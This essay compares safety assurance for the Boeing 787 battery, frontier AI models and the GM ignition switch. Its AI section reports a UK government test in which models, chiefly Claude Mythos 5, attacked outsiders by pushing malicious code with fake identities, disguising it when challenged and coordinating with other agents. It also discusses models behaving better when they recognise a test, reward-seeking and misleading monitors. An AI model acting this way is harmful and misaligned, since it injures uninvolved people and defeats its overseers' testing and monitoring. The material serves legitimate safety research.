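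The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing of a complex system may be impossible. The one-in-a-billion figure is therefore always calculated. The calculation depends on parts with a long record of use, on failures being independent, and on a controlled process for catching design mistakes. New technology has no such record, and engineers are less likely to know which of its failures are connected.

### What Boeing knew about its batteries

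The 787 was to be the first large airliner with permanently installed, rechargeable lithium-ion batteries. Its main battery and the battery for its auxiliary power unit, a small engine in the tail, were the same eight-cell model. *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes how Boeing and the FAA assessed the batteries.

The danger was thermal runaway. If a lithium-ion cell gets hot enough, reactions inside it give off more heat, which speeds up the reactions until the cell bursts its vent and releases hot gas and flammable liquid. The heat may then start the same process in the next cell. The FAA knew of the general danger. It noted in 2006 that makers of phones and electric cars had had trouble with such batteries, and in 2007 it issued nine special conditions for the 787. One required the cells to stay at a safe temperature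 during any foreseeable charging or discharging.

Boeing classed battery venting with fire as catastrophic and venting without fire as hazardous. Its engineers believed that only overcharging could cause a fire, so they required overcharge protection with a failure probability of no more than one in a billion. They expected a short circuit inside a cell to produce only smoke, and only from that cell.

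That expectation relied heavily on one test. In November 2006 GS Yuasa, the Japanese company that made the batteries, drove a steel nail through one cell of a charged battery. The cell smoked, and its neighbours warmed up but didn't vent. But the battery was an early version, tested at an ordinary in-flight temperature, and its metal case lacked the electrical earth connection it would have on the aircraft. After the 2013 failures, Japanese investigators ran the nail test three times, and the runaway spread to other cells only in the two tests with an earthed case. The NTSB repeated the test without the earth connection at 70°C, the battery's maximum operating temperature, and every cell went into runaway. Boeing had set the same maximum as for the nickel-cadmium batteries on its other aircraft, although the lithium-ion cells began to heat themselves at 62°C.

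The estimate of one venting in ten million hours came from about 14,000 industrial cells of similar design, none of which had ever failed. GS Yuasa used statistics to turn that record into a failure rate. If each cell had run for a year, the record would cover about 123 million cell-hours, and the upper bound described above would be one failure in 41 million hours per cell. A 787 has sixteen of these cells in its two batteries, so the bound for an aircraft would be about one in 2.6 million hours. That is a higher rate than Boeing's estimate, but still about a hundred times lower than the actual rate.

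The bigger mistake was to treat the way cells behaved in industrial use as evidence of how they would behave in an aircraft. The NTSB found no documented comparison of the two uses, although an aircraft battery goes through changes of altitude that an industrial one does not.

There had been warnings. In November 2006 a development battery went into thermal runaway while charging for a test, and a fire broke out in a supplier's main building. In July 2009 a cell vented during a test of the electrical system. The runaway didn't spread to other cells. A Boeing witness later cited this, along with the nail test, as evidence that runaway wouldn't spread, but nobody had designed the 2009 test to check that.

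Several sets of reviewers missed the problem, partly because Boeing's safety assessment never identified the assumption that runaway would stay in one cell. As a result, the battery's specification did not require it to cope with a cell in runaway, and no certification test checked whether it could. The reviewers, some of them Boeing employees acting for the FAA, saw little that would have led them to question the assumption. The FAA had also not audited GS Yuasa, because it regarded the battery as a backup and therefore not critical. When investigators visited the factory after the fire, they found that its process could leave welding debris and wrinkled foil inside the cells, either of which can cause a short circuit.

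### Two failures in 52,000 hours

On 7 January 2013, cleaners found smoke in the cabin of a Japan Airlines 787 parked at a gate in Boston. A mechanic opened the equipment bay and saw two flames at the front of the battery case. The passengers had already left, and the only injury was a minor one to a firefighter. On 16 January, the main battery of an All Nippon Airways 787 failed in flight over Japan, and the crew made an emergency landing. The FAA grounded the American 787s the same day, and regulators in other countries grounded theirs.

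If Boeing's estimate had been right, the expected number of such events would have been

52,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 0.0052.

For rare, independent events, the chance of two or more is roughly half the square of the expected number. Here that chance is about 1 in 74,000, or roughly 1 in 18,500 if the estimate applied to each of the aircraft's two batteries separately. People notice the estimates that fail, but even among a hundred correct estimates, the chance that at least one would look as bad as 1 in 74,000 is only about 1 in 740.

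The observed rate was one venting in 26,000 hours, nearly 400 times the estimate. Two events are too few to determine the true rate precisely, but even a rate of one in 146,000 hours, about 70 times the estimate, would have had only about a 5% chance of producing them.

The NTSB traced the Boston fire to a short circuit inside one cell but could not determine for certain what had caused the short. According to FlightGlobal, Japanese investigators could not pinpoint the cause of the other failure either. The 787 returned to service in April 2013 without a confirmed cause, as the Comet had in March 1954. The Comet's engineers had guarded against a list of suspected causes that did not include the true one. Boeing reduced the known risks by insulating the cells from each other and narrowing the battery's voltage range, but it also put the battery in a sealed steel enclosure with a titanium duct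 leading outside. If the battery fails for a reason nobody has thought of, the enclosure is still there to contain the heat and the duct to carry the gas away from the cabin.

A year later, on 14 January 2014, a technician in the cockpit of a 787 parked at Narita, near Tokyo, saw white smoke rising from beneath the fuselage (Japan Civil Aviation Bureau, *Assessment Report*, 2014). The redesign had not stopped batteries from failing, but the smoke was outside the aircraft, where a working duct would send it.

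FlightGlobal quotes the NTSB's finding that Boeing had failed to design for the worst effects of a short circuit, and that the FAA had failed to notice. Certification had gone badly wrong on the part of the aircraft where experience was most limited, even though the FAA had recognised the technology as new and written special rules for it.

The estimate of one venting in ten million flight hours was still useful, because the 787's service record could show that it was wrong. Two ventings in 52,000 hours were clearly inconsistent with it. In March 2014 a joint FAA and Boeing team concluded that the 787 "was soundly designed" and "met its intended safety level", but people can argue for a long time about a phrase like "soundly designed". The error in the battery estimate showed up within 52,000 hours because it was so large. A small error could go undetected for decades. If the true rate of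 a catastrophic failure were one in 100 million hours instead of one in a billion, a fleet would have to fly 100 million hours before anyone should expect to see it once.

### What carries over to AI

No frontier AI model has to pass anything like type certification. Özcan's *Establishing AI risk thresholds* compared AI with nuclear energy, food, medicines and aviation, and found that governments commonly define the acceptable level of risk in those industries. AI companies mostly govern themselves, using loosely defined conditions. So when a model misbehaves, there is usually no stated failure rate that the incident could contradict.

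Bloomfield and Rushby asked which parts of aviation's method could transfer to AI. They divide the method into eight steps: describe the environment, write the system's requirements, analyse the hazards, write safety requirements, check that these cover the hazards, specify how the system will work, verify that it works that way, and make the overall case for safety. The first five are difficult for a general-purpose model because its developer doesn't know where people will use it, whereas the designers of the 787's battery at least knew it would sit in an equipment bay. Specifying and verifying the system are difficult because nobody understands in detail how the model works. That leaves testing from the outside, which in their view gives "very low confidence".

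Suppose evaluators send a model 1,000 dangerous requests and it refuses them all. By the same reasoning as before, the upper bound on its failure rate is 3 in 1,000. If users send it a million such requests a week, the test result is consistent with up to 3,000 failures a week. This assumes that users word their requests much as the evaluators did.

AI developers have an advantage over Boeing in testing because they can run thousands of copies of a model at once, which makes three billion trials less impractical than 342,000 years of flying. But the trials have to resemble real use, someone has to recognise the failures, and the trials have to be repeated for each new model.

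Bloomfield and Rushby think two of aviation's methods could still help. The first is the assurance case, a written argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it. When the claim is about safety, people often call it a safety case. In Bloomfield and Rushby's version, the writers also record every doubt they can think of, and must either refute each one or openly accept the risk. The writers also separate the measurements from the more useful claim people want to draw from them.

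The nail test shows why that separation matters. GS Yuasa had found that a runaway did not spread in one early battery that was cool and unearthed. The useful claim was that a runaway would not spread in any battery on any 787. Writing the two statements side by side would have given people reason to ask about heat, earthing and design changes, all of which the company could have tested. An AI company could likewise write down that a model behaved well in an evaluation, next to the claim that it will behave well for customers. The company could not always design a decisive test of that claim, but it would at least have a record of the doubt.

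They also suggest adding a guard, a simpler component that people can trust, around one that they cannot fully trust. The 787's steel enclosure does a similar job, since it protects the aircraft even if no one knows why a cell failed. Bloomfield and Rushby found no mention of such designs in the corporate and national AI frameworks they examined in 2024. The usual remedy was to adjust the model itself, which they compared to "the fox guarding the henhouse".

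Guards work best when checking a result is easier than producing it. A failing battery can threaten an aircraft in only a few ways, and engineers can measure heat and pressure. A simple check for whether a long computer program, or a month of an agent's work, is harmful is much harder to write. A developer could use a second AI model as the guard, but if the two models learned from similar data, they may share the same blind spots. Unlike a battery in its box, an agent looking for ways to complete a task might also find a way around its guard.

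#### A proposal to certify AI by statistics

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) want AI regulation to have its own numerical limit on failure probability. They point out that neither the EU's AI Act nor the main US framework sets one. Under their proposal, a public authority would first set the highest acceptable failure probability and the range of conditions it covers. They insist that this is a value judgement engineers cannot make alone. The developer would then test the system by sampling, and the system would pass only if the upper bound on its failure rate was below the limit.

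In the sampling method, the tester takes an input, such as a photograph of a pedestrian, and makes many slightly altered copies. For each copy, the tester records the network's highest confidence score for any wrong answer. If these scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the tester can calculate how often the score would be high enough to cause a mistake, including mistakes too rare to appear in the sample. The tester repeats this for many inputs and averages the results, adding a margin for sampling error.

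Levy and Perl use an automatic braking system as an example and borrow aviation's limit of one in a billion per hour. They present it as a proof of concept and do not certify a real system. They say a developer can use a standard formula, Hoeffding's inequality, to calculate the necessary sample size in advance, but they don't give the number. For a limit of one in a billion per image and 99% confidence, the formula requires about 2.3 billion billion images, even if the tester finds no risk of error in any of them. Testing them at a million images a second would take about 73,000 years.

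Using a bell curve does not solve this problem. A one-in-a-billion event lies about six standard deviations from the average, far beyond anything in a sample of ordinary size, so the tester would have to trust the curve where there are no data. When researchers checked the method against exact counts for a language model, it came within 0.17 percentage points. That is accurate enough for many purposes, but the error is more than a million times larger than one in a billion.

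Levy and Perl acknowledge that the assumption of a normal distribution often fails for language models, and their certificate would not cover deliberate attacks or conditions outside the agreed range. They also cite a finding that small changes of wording made leading models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5 to 20% of the time. With failure rates that high, a regulator could begin with a much more modest limit. About 3,000 representative trials without a failure would support a claimed failure rate of at most one in 1,000, and if the model then did worse in use, everyone could see that the claim was wrong. Such a limit would be useful for failures that people can survive and count. It would offer no assurance about an unrecoverable failure, since even one would be too many.

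## A UK government test of Claude Mythos 5: what testing behaviour can show

Frontier AI has no equivalent of the stress theory that applied to the Comet's windows or of the 787's type certificate, so most of what people know about a model's safety comes from testing how it behaves. The UK AI Security Institute, a research organisation inside the British government, runs these tests on the most capable models. In July 2026 it was measuring how well several models could break into computer networks when one of them, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, began attacking people who had nothing to do with the test.

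The institute had not been looking for this behaviour. Over the next three months, its researchers reran the episode under different conditions, much as Hall's team had pressurised a Comet cabin in a tank.

### The July test

According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the exercise compared an established practice network with a new one, using seven models and 122 runs. In each run, a model worked alone over many steps to find a protected piece of data inside a simulated network. To measure the most a model could do, the institute allowed access to the open internet and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. The public does not get these models in that configuration.

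On 28 July the institute's security staff noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. They stopped every run within an hour. Their review found 10 runs in which a model had gone beyond its task and acted against real people or organisations. They counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 first tried the permitted routes and failed. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), it then concluded that the target network got software from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and chose a project whose developer had no connection with the test. It submitted malicious code to the project and used fake identities to press for approval. When another developer warned that the code was malicious, the model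 tried to make it look harmless and kept going until it used up its allowance of text. Nobody approved the code, and the institute found no resulting harm.

The test was partly to blame. In some runs the instructions wrongly put a necessary part of the network off limits, so the task looked impossible within the rules. But Mythos 5 also misbehaved in runs with correct instructions. Nobody had told the models to leave outsiders alone. UK AISI explained that it had not been clear that models with safety training needed this instruction.

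Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21%. The runs were not fully independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. The failures were connected, as when one fire disables both of an aircraft's pumps. Even 43 independent runs would leave a plausible range of about 11% to 35% for the true rate under these conditions, and these runs contain less information than independent ones would.

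### Replaying the attack

During the attack, Mythos 5 called its targets "personas" and reasoned that they were part of the exercise. This suggests the innocent explanation that the model attacked because it believed no real people were involved. If so, correcting that belief should have stopped the attack.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a task outgrows the limit, the software has the model summarise its work and continue from the summary. Their method relies on the fact that editing this summary changes the model's record of its earlier work.

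The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones, then added up to 16 clarifications, including that the developer's account was older than the exercise, that the developer was not an authorised target, and that the attack would affect real people. They restarted the model from the edited summary and let it work for up to 50 turns. An AI model simulated internet responses, so nothing Mythos 5 did could reach anyone.

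They ran 25 replays at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16, which made 225 replays per model. The clarifications made no difference to how often Mythos 5 attacked. With all 16 in place, it continued in every one of the 25 replays. ("Continued" includes preparing an attack as well as carrying one out.)

The researchers also questioned the model directly, starting from the same edited summaries. After about four clarifications, it usually answered correctly that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. So Mythos 5 could draw the right conclusion from its information when asked, but it attacked anyway while working on the task.

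Mythos 5 responded much more to an explicit prohibition than to the reasons for one. When the researchers added a section telling the model not to attack, on top of the 16 clarifications, it continued in only 3 of 25 replays, down from all 25. Chance cannot plausibly explain that drop. The facts about the developer had not changed, and the earlier clarifications already put the developer outside the authorised targets. Better instructions can therefore prevent many such attacks, but only those that somebody has thought to prohibit.

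Other models behaved like Mythos 5. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. The result depends partly on how the question was worded. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the developer was real, they found a clear mismatch between answers and behaviour in just three models, all from Anthropic.

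#### Bad arguments in one direction

The researchers also compiled 15 arguments for the developer being simulated that they judged clearly invalid, and counted how often Mythos 5 used each one. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the test's designers had planted the project, but many human programmers keep such a file. In 12%, it cited the date, 2026, as evidence that the environment was fake, although the year really was 2026.

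Every invalid argument supported the conclusion that the developer was simulated. The model also became more likely to reach this conclusion as an attack went on, even with all 16 clarifications in place. The researchers had another AI model judge the evidence Mythos 5 had gathered along the way. In 18 of 25 runs, the second model judged that the evidence counted against the developer being part of the exercise. It judged that the evidence supported this idea in one run and made no difference in six.

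Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning". They suspect that the model's reasoning drifts towards whatever conclusion would let it finish the task acceptably. Less capable Anthropic models produced fewer bad arguments, so lack of ability does not explain the pattern.

### What replays can establish about a cause

An experimenter can show that something is a cause by changing only that thing and seeing whether the outcome changes. The replays meet this standard for a narrow question. They show that missing information about the developer was not what kept the attack going in the simulated version, and that a direct order usually stopped it. In one respect this is better evidence than the Comet tank test provided, because the institute could restart the same model from the same point 25 times, while Hall had one cabin, which he could test to failure only once before repairing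 it.

However, the replays started in the middle of an attack, when the summary already contained the model's plans and a list of what it had done. They can show what makes Mythos 5 continue an attack, but something else may have made it start. XenoSpectrum reports that recognising harm early reduced attacks, while attacks that had begun almost never stopped, so the causes of starting and continuing may well differ.

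Replays also cannot show why the model has this tendency. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training may have favoured models that act on convenient false conclusions, because such models complete more tasks. They call their evidence relatively indirect because they lacked information about how Anthropic trained the model. A direct test would be to train two models identically except for what earns a reward, then run the replays on both. Anthropic could do that, but an outside tester with access only to the finished model could not.

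Another problem is that much of the evidence came from the model under investigation. The researchers relied heavily on its chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before acting, and on its answers to questions. Nobody knows how to verify either. By contrast, Hall's strain gauges were independent of the cabin. Interpretability might eventually supply an independent measurement for models.

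### A hundred more scenarios

One incident might be a fluke of one task, so the institute also built 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges. In each, a model had an authorised target and a history of failed attempts, and could find a way to attack an outsider instead. The researchers recorded how often each of eight models tried to deliver malicious code to the outsider. They also read the models' reasoning to see why some stopped.

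| Model | Developer | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 60% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 300 | 32% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 200 | 8% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 500 | 7% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 1% | out of scope or harmful |
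| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 300 | 0.3% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 300 | 0% | out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 500 | 0% | practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it saw practical obstacles, so it might attack if the attack were easier or the model more skilled. OpenAI's later, more capable models attacked more often. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because the model reached its text limit before the test ended in 153 of its 200 runs.

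Opus 5.5 had no failures in 300 trials, but by the bound used for the 787, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1%, even if the trials were independent. They were 100 scenarios, each run three times. If a model tends to behave the same way whenever it is given the same scenario, the test is closer to 100 independent trials, and the bound for new scenarios of this kind is about 3%.

### When a model recognises the test

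The most encouraging pattern in the table is the fall from 60% for Mythos 5 to almost nothing for later Anthropic models. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggested better safety training may have contributed, while the institute could not rule out that the newer models were careful because they recognised that they were being tested.

Mythos 5's reasoning raised the possibility of a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as intended and respects its limits) in only 2% of runs. Later Anthropic models raised it much more often, and were also better at identifying the test's purpose when asked. Better training and suspicion of a test would therefore both produce the same low attack rates, which makes them hard to tell apart in the test. In real use, a model with better training should also leave strangers alone, whereas a model that behaves well only because it suspects a test may not.

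A little arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose testers run a model n times and see no attacks, and the model recognises the test in a share r of the runs. If it always behaves well when it recognises a test, those runs reveal nothing about how it behaves at other times. The upper bound on its failure rate when it does not suspect a test becomes

3 ÷ (n × (1 − r)).

With 300 independent runs, the bound is 1% if the model never recognises the test. If it recognised the test in 80% of runs, a figure chosen for illustration, only 60 runs would be informative and the bound would be 5%. If it recognised every test, no number of runs would give a useful bound. The runs in which a model fails to notice a test may also be unusual, which would make them a poor guide to ordinary use.

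Engineers' tests can mislead too. De Havilland had accidentally strengthened its test cabin, and GS Yuasa's nail test used a battery without an earth connection. The differences between those tests and real service were physical, so engineers could find them, remove them and test again. If a model recognises a test and changes its behaviour, which a cabin cannot do, the act of testing affects the result. Making a test more realistic may help for a while, but a more capable model may find clues that a weaker one missed.

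Volkswagen's diesel cars are a closer parallel than wings or batteries. In 2015 US regulators announced that the company had installed software in them that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during the tests. People wrote that software deliberately, whereas a language model can learn to recognise tests without being programmed to, as part of a general skill at reading situations. Researchers measured the cars' exhaust on the open road and found that they polluted more there than in tests. Developers can similarly check how a model behaves in real use.

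Monitoring real use is also difficult, because a monitor that reads a model's reasoning can be misled by it. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that its monitoring system would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in a separate incident, because the model's reasoning made its actions look justified.

#### Errors in both directions

Recognising a test can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. In 89% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote that its tool results were fabricated. They were, and a model might attack more readily in a setting it has recognised as harmless than it would in real life, so the 32% figure for GPT-6 Astra could be too high. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that the attacks still broke the rules of the task, and they advise testers to take bad behaviour seriously even when a model labels its surroundings as simulated.

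This advice makes sense because models also mistake reality for a simulation. Mythos 5 did so in July. In 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic, OpenAI found signs that a model thought it was in a simulation. Such mistakes are dangerous if a model is less careful when it thinks it is in a simulation, and a tester who dismisses every attack by a model that suspects a simulation would miss this danger.

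Better measurement could separate some of these effects. Anthropic already looks inside its models for signs that awareness of a test affected a particular choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company found such signs in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether this awareness makes the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, readers cannot correct the test results for the effect of awareness. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that test awareness may be more common than the company believes.

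A model will not necessarily recognise that it is being tested. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes tests that models could not reliably tell from real deployment. That was in April, and the models have changed since, so testers would have to establish this again for each new model.

### A perfect score and a billion uses

Even if all these problems were solved and a model completed 10,000 realistic trials without a dangerous failure, the 3 ÷ T bound would allow a failure rate of up to 3 in 10,000. At a billion uses a day, that would be up to 300,000 dangerous failures a day.

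That is an upper limit. The true number could be zero, and the test cannot distinguish between the two. To show with the same confidence that there would be no more than one failure a day on average, testers would need three billion trials without a failure. These figures hold only if the trials resemble real use. In the institute's 43 runs, Mythos 5 had internet access, no filters and sometimes an impossible task, so the 21% rate cannot be applied to ordinary customers. Similarly, a clean record on short questions is weak evidence of how a model would behave during a month of unsupervised work.

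### Failures that nobody was testing for

The bound also applies only to failures that testers would recognise. Testing can expose an unknown failure mode, but often by luck. The institute set out in July to measure hacking skill. It learned about the attacks on outsiders because its security staff noticed odd network traffic, and it built the 100 scenarios afterwards. Something similar happened to Boeing in 2009, when a battery cell vented during a test of something else.

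Ordinary tests are particularly bad at exposing reward-seeking. The grader usually rewards what the user wants, so a reward-seeking model and a helpful one give the same answers. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark et al., July 2026), the Apollo Research and OpenAI experiment described earlier, distinguished the two by setting the grader's criteria against the user's wishes. The model that increasingly favoured the answers its grader rewarded was a version of OpenAI's o3 with no safety training.

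The evidence from other models is mixed on whether reinforcement learning produces reward-seekers. If it does, a reward-seeker would have a strong reason to do well on any test it expects someone to grade. Its good score would accurately measure its behaviour on the test, but would be a misleading guide to how it behaves when it doesn't expect to be graded.

Other evidence comes from counts of misbehaviour outside planned safety tests. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reported 44 incidents at four developers in May 2026. By September, OpenAI had issued notices about three incidents of its own, including the Hugging Face breach, and nine further reports of misalignment. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* put OpenAI's total at 19 cases by mid-October. Most of those dated from May or June, so the autumn rise in published cases partly reflects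 delays in disclosure.

These counts show that such failures happen at more than one company and with more than one kind of model. They cannot be used to calculate a failure rate, because nobody has published the number of comparable opportunities for failure. They also depend on how hard people look. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes one search in unusual detail. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. In August, staff found a fourth incident, from January, in a set of transcripts the scan had missed.

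Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is evidence that similar cases were not common in those records. Most of the transcripts showed no sign of internet access and so offered little chance of this kind of failure, which means that four in 481 million is not the failure rate. The search also used one of the company's own models to judge the others, and they might share blind spots.

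### Cheap, fast and exact copies

The best reply to these worries is that AI developers can run many exact copies of a model. Each copy requires only computing time, and because the copies are identical, testers avoid the kind of scatter that confused the Comet tests. A model may still act differently from one run to the next, but testers can measure that variation by repeating the run. If a developer changes the model, it can repeat the whole set of tests within days.

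The institute's investigation supports much of this reply. In less than three months, it completed 2,250 replays on ten models and 3,300 runs of the new scenarios. The researchers ruled out an attractive explanation, found an instruction that helped, and showed that the problem extended to a second company's models. After the 787 fires, by contrast, investigators compared a handful of nail tests and never confirmed what had started the short circuit. AI developers are probably better placed than aircraft makers to learn from a failure that people already know about and can stage safely.

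Running many trials helps less when failures are rare and tasks are long. For illustration, if testing a short question costs one cent, three billion trials would cost $30 million, which a large developer could pay. If testing a long task costs $10, the same number of trials would cost $30 billion. If an AI model judges the trials, its error rate also has to be lower than the failure rate the testers want to measure.

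The institute could reproduce Mythos 5 exactly, but it had to use another AI model to simulate GitHub and the people there. GPT-6 Astra recognised the simulation so often that the researchers left it out of their main replay analysis. More runs would have made the estimate more precise, but they would not have made the simulation more convincing. Test results also go out of date quickly, since the figure was 60% for Mythos 5 but 0.3% for Mythos 5.1. That was an improvement, but the next version could be worse, and testers could not learn that from the old model's results.

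In addition to better testing, the institute has stopped giving models open internet access as standard in its cyber tests and is adding monitoring that can block an action as it happens. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) argues that test environments must prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected. Boeing reached a similar position when it put the 787's battery in a steel box. The institute can do this because it controls the machines its tests run on. A developer can't contain an agent as tightly when customers want it to use their email, files and the internet.

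## The General Motors ignition switch: what liability exposes and deters

Product liability, a maker's legal duty to pay for harm caused by a defective product, gives victims a reason to find out what went wrong. It should also give makers a reason to prevent the harm. Lawsuits helped to expose a faulty ignition switch in small General Motors (GM) cars, a defect that the US regulator had missed. But this happened about ten years after the first complaints, and in that time the threat of being sued had not led GM to fix the cars it had already sold.

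### How the US regulates cars

Unlike aircraft makers, American carmakers don't need approval before they sell a new design. Under a 1966 law, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets safety standards and each maker certifies that its own cars meet them. NHTSA buys and tests a sample of cars. A maker that finds a safety defect must report it within five working days and recall the cars, and NHTSA can order a recall if the maker refuses.

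The sample tests can only catch breaches of a federal standard. GM itself specified the force needed to turn an ignition key, so NHTSA had to learn about the switch from complaints, crashes and the reports that automakers must file. The U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA’s Efforts* (2015), an audit prompted by the case, found that NHTSA had never used its power to inspect automakers' records for these reports. The head of its defects office told the auditors that it relied on an "honor system".

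### A switch that turned too easily

A plunger and spring inside the switch hold the key in the "run" position. GM's specification required a torque (turning force) of at least 15 newton-centimetres to move the key, about what a 150-gram weight exerts at the end of a 10-centimetre lever. The switch repeatedly fell short in the supplier's tests in 2001 and early 2002. The engineer in charge wrote that he was "tired of the switch from hell" and let production go ahead, because he did not want to delay it or compromise the switch's electrical performance. GM later admitted this in a statement of facts attached to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Verified Complaint* (2015).

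GM put the switch in the Saturn Ion in 2002 and the Chevrolet Cobalt in 2004. If a driver's knee bumped the key, the engine could cut out while the car was moving. The driver would then lose power steering and power brakes, and the module that fires the air bags would shut down.

Customers, journalists and GM employees soon reported stalls. GM engineers opened an inquiry in November 2004 and closed it four months later without finding "an acceptable business case" for any remedy. GM also turned down a change to the head of the key that would have cost less than a dollar a car. The engineers making these decisions did not regard a stall as a safety problem or realise that it disabled the air bags, although other GM employees had understood the effect on the air bags by 2001. GM sent dealers a bulletin offering an insert for the key, but only about 430 customers received the insert. A manager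 kept the word "stall" out of the bulletin to avoid attracting NHTSA's attention.

In April 2006 the engineer who had approved the switch authorised a better one with a longer plunger. Against GM's normal practice, he kept the old part number, so nobody could tell the two switches apart without opening them. The change made new cars safer but left older cars on the road with the original switch. When GM's investigators asked him in 2012 why air bags were failing in older Cobalts but not newer ones, he told them that no relevant part had changed.

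### What the regulator missed

In September 2003, the driver of a Saturn Ion told NHTSA that the engine had shut off three times after a knee hit the keys. A contractor classified the complaint under "headlights". By the time of the recall, NHTSA had received 9,266 complaints of all kinds about the affected models.

The best clue came from a crash in Wisconsin in October 2006 that killed two teenagers. A state trooper examined the car and wrote that the switch appeared to have been in the "accessory" position, which would have stopped the air bags from deploying. GM gave NHTSA the trooper's report in June 2007. Two NHTSA employees reviewed it, but neither recorded the link between the switch and the air bags.

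That September another employee proposed an investigation, citing 29 crashes and four deaths in which air bags had failed to deploy. A panel turned it down in November without recording why. Staff later told the auditors that the panel had blamed unworn seat belts and cars leaving the road. NHTSA's air bag investigator also argued that comparable cars had a similar rate of complaints. The employee assigned to watch the issue left in 2008, and nobody took over. A colleague raised it again in 2010 but dropped it because complaints were becoming less frequent.

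By 2014 NHTSA had a single employee screening about 330 complaints a day, who set aside around 90% of them. According to the Associated Press' *U.S. auto safety agency admits flaws, starts reforms after GM case* (2015), the agency acknowledged that its staff had not understood air bag technology and had failed to challenge what GM told them. They also gave too much weight to complaint rates, which show how often people report a problem but not what causes it. The trooper had examined one car closely enough to suggest a cause.

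### What the lawsuits found

A lawsuit also lets the victim's lawyer investigate one crash closely. The lawyer can hire engineers, demand documents and question the carmaker's employees under oath, and has a financial reason to keep going.

Brooke Melton, 29, died in Georgia in March 2010 after her 2005 Cobalt crashed. Her parents sued GM, and in October 2012 their lawyer contacted Mark Hood, an engineer who specialises in failures. *Florida PE Helps Solve GM Ignition Switch Mystery* (National Society of Professional Engineers, 2014) describes his investigation. Hood found that a replacement switch from a dealer was harder to turn than an old one. He then collected switches from wrecked Cobalts in salvage yards, measured them, compared X-rays and took them apart, and found that the plungers were different. In slides for a congressional hearing, his firm, McSwain Engineering (2014), gave the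 torque as 9.24 newton-centimetres for the 2005 switch and 17.57 for the replacement.

In April 2013 the Meltons' lawyer questioned the GM engineer under oath and showed him X-rays of the two switches. The engineer denied knowing of any change that would explain the difference between them. The next day he took apart two switches himself and saw the difference.

Hood discovered the change of part, but GM staff had already connected the switch with the air bags in spring 2012, after using fishing scales from a bait shop to measure the force needed to turn switches at a salvage yard. Lawsuits had helped there too, because GM's lawyers had noticed a pattern in the claims they were handling and in July 2011 pressed the company's safety investigators to look into it. In June 2012 an expert working for the victims of a crash in Virginia also blamed the switch.

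GM still did not recall the cars. Some of its staff first wanted an affordable remedy, enough spare parts and a complete explanation of why later cars were unaffected. GM announced the first recall on 7 February 2014, about 20 months after its own staff had identified the defect. At least one more person died during those months, in a crash in Quebec.

The threat of damages also gave GM a reason to settle cases quietly. Its outside lawyers warned that a jury would almost certainly find the switch defective, and GM settled with the Meltons for $5 million in August 2013. Settling before trial ends a family's power to demand evidence and prevents a jury from hearing what the family has already found. The Meltons later sued to undo the settlement, alleging that GM had covered up what it knew, and the judge refused to dismiss their case, according to LexisNexis.

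### How far liability had deterred GM

The recall grew to about 2.6 million cars worldwide, according to Fortune (2015). GM acknowledged 15 deaths, but a compensation fund it set up under the lawyer Kenneth Feinberg accepted 124 death claims. In all, the fund received 4,343 claims and accepted 399. CNNMoney (2015) reports that it paid out $594.5 million, including at least $1 million for each person killed. GM also forfeited $900 million in a deal to avoid prosecution and agreed to pay $575 million to settle most of the civil suits. The Associated Press' *GM ignition switch fund pays out $594.5M on 399 claims* reports that GM put its total cost at over $5.3 billion.

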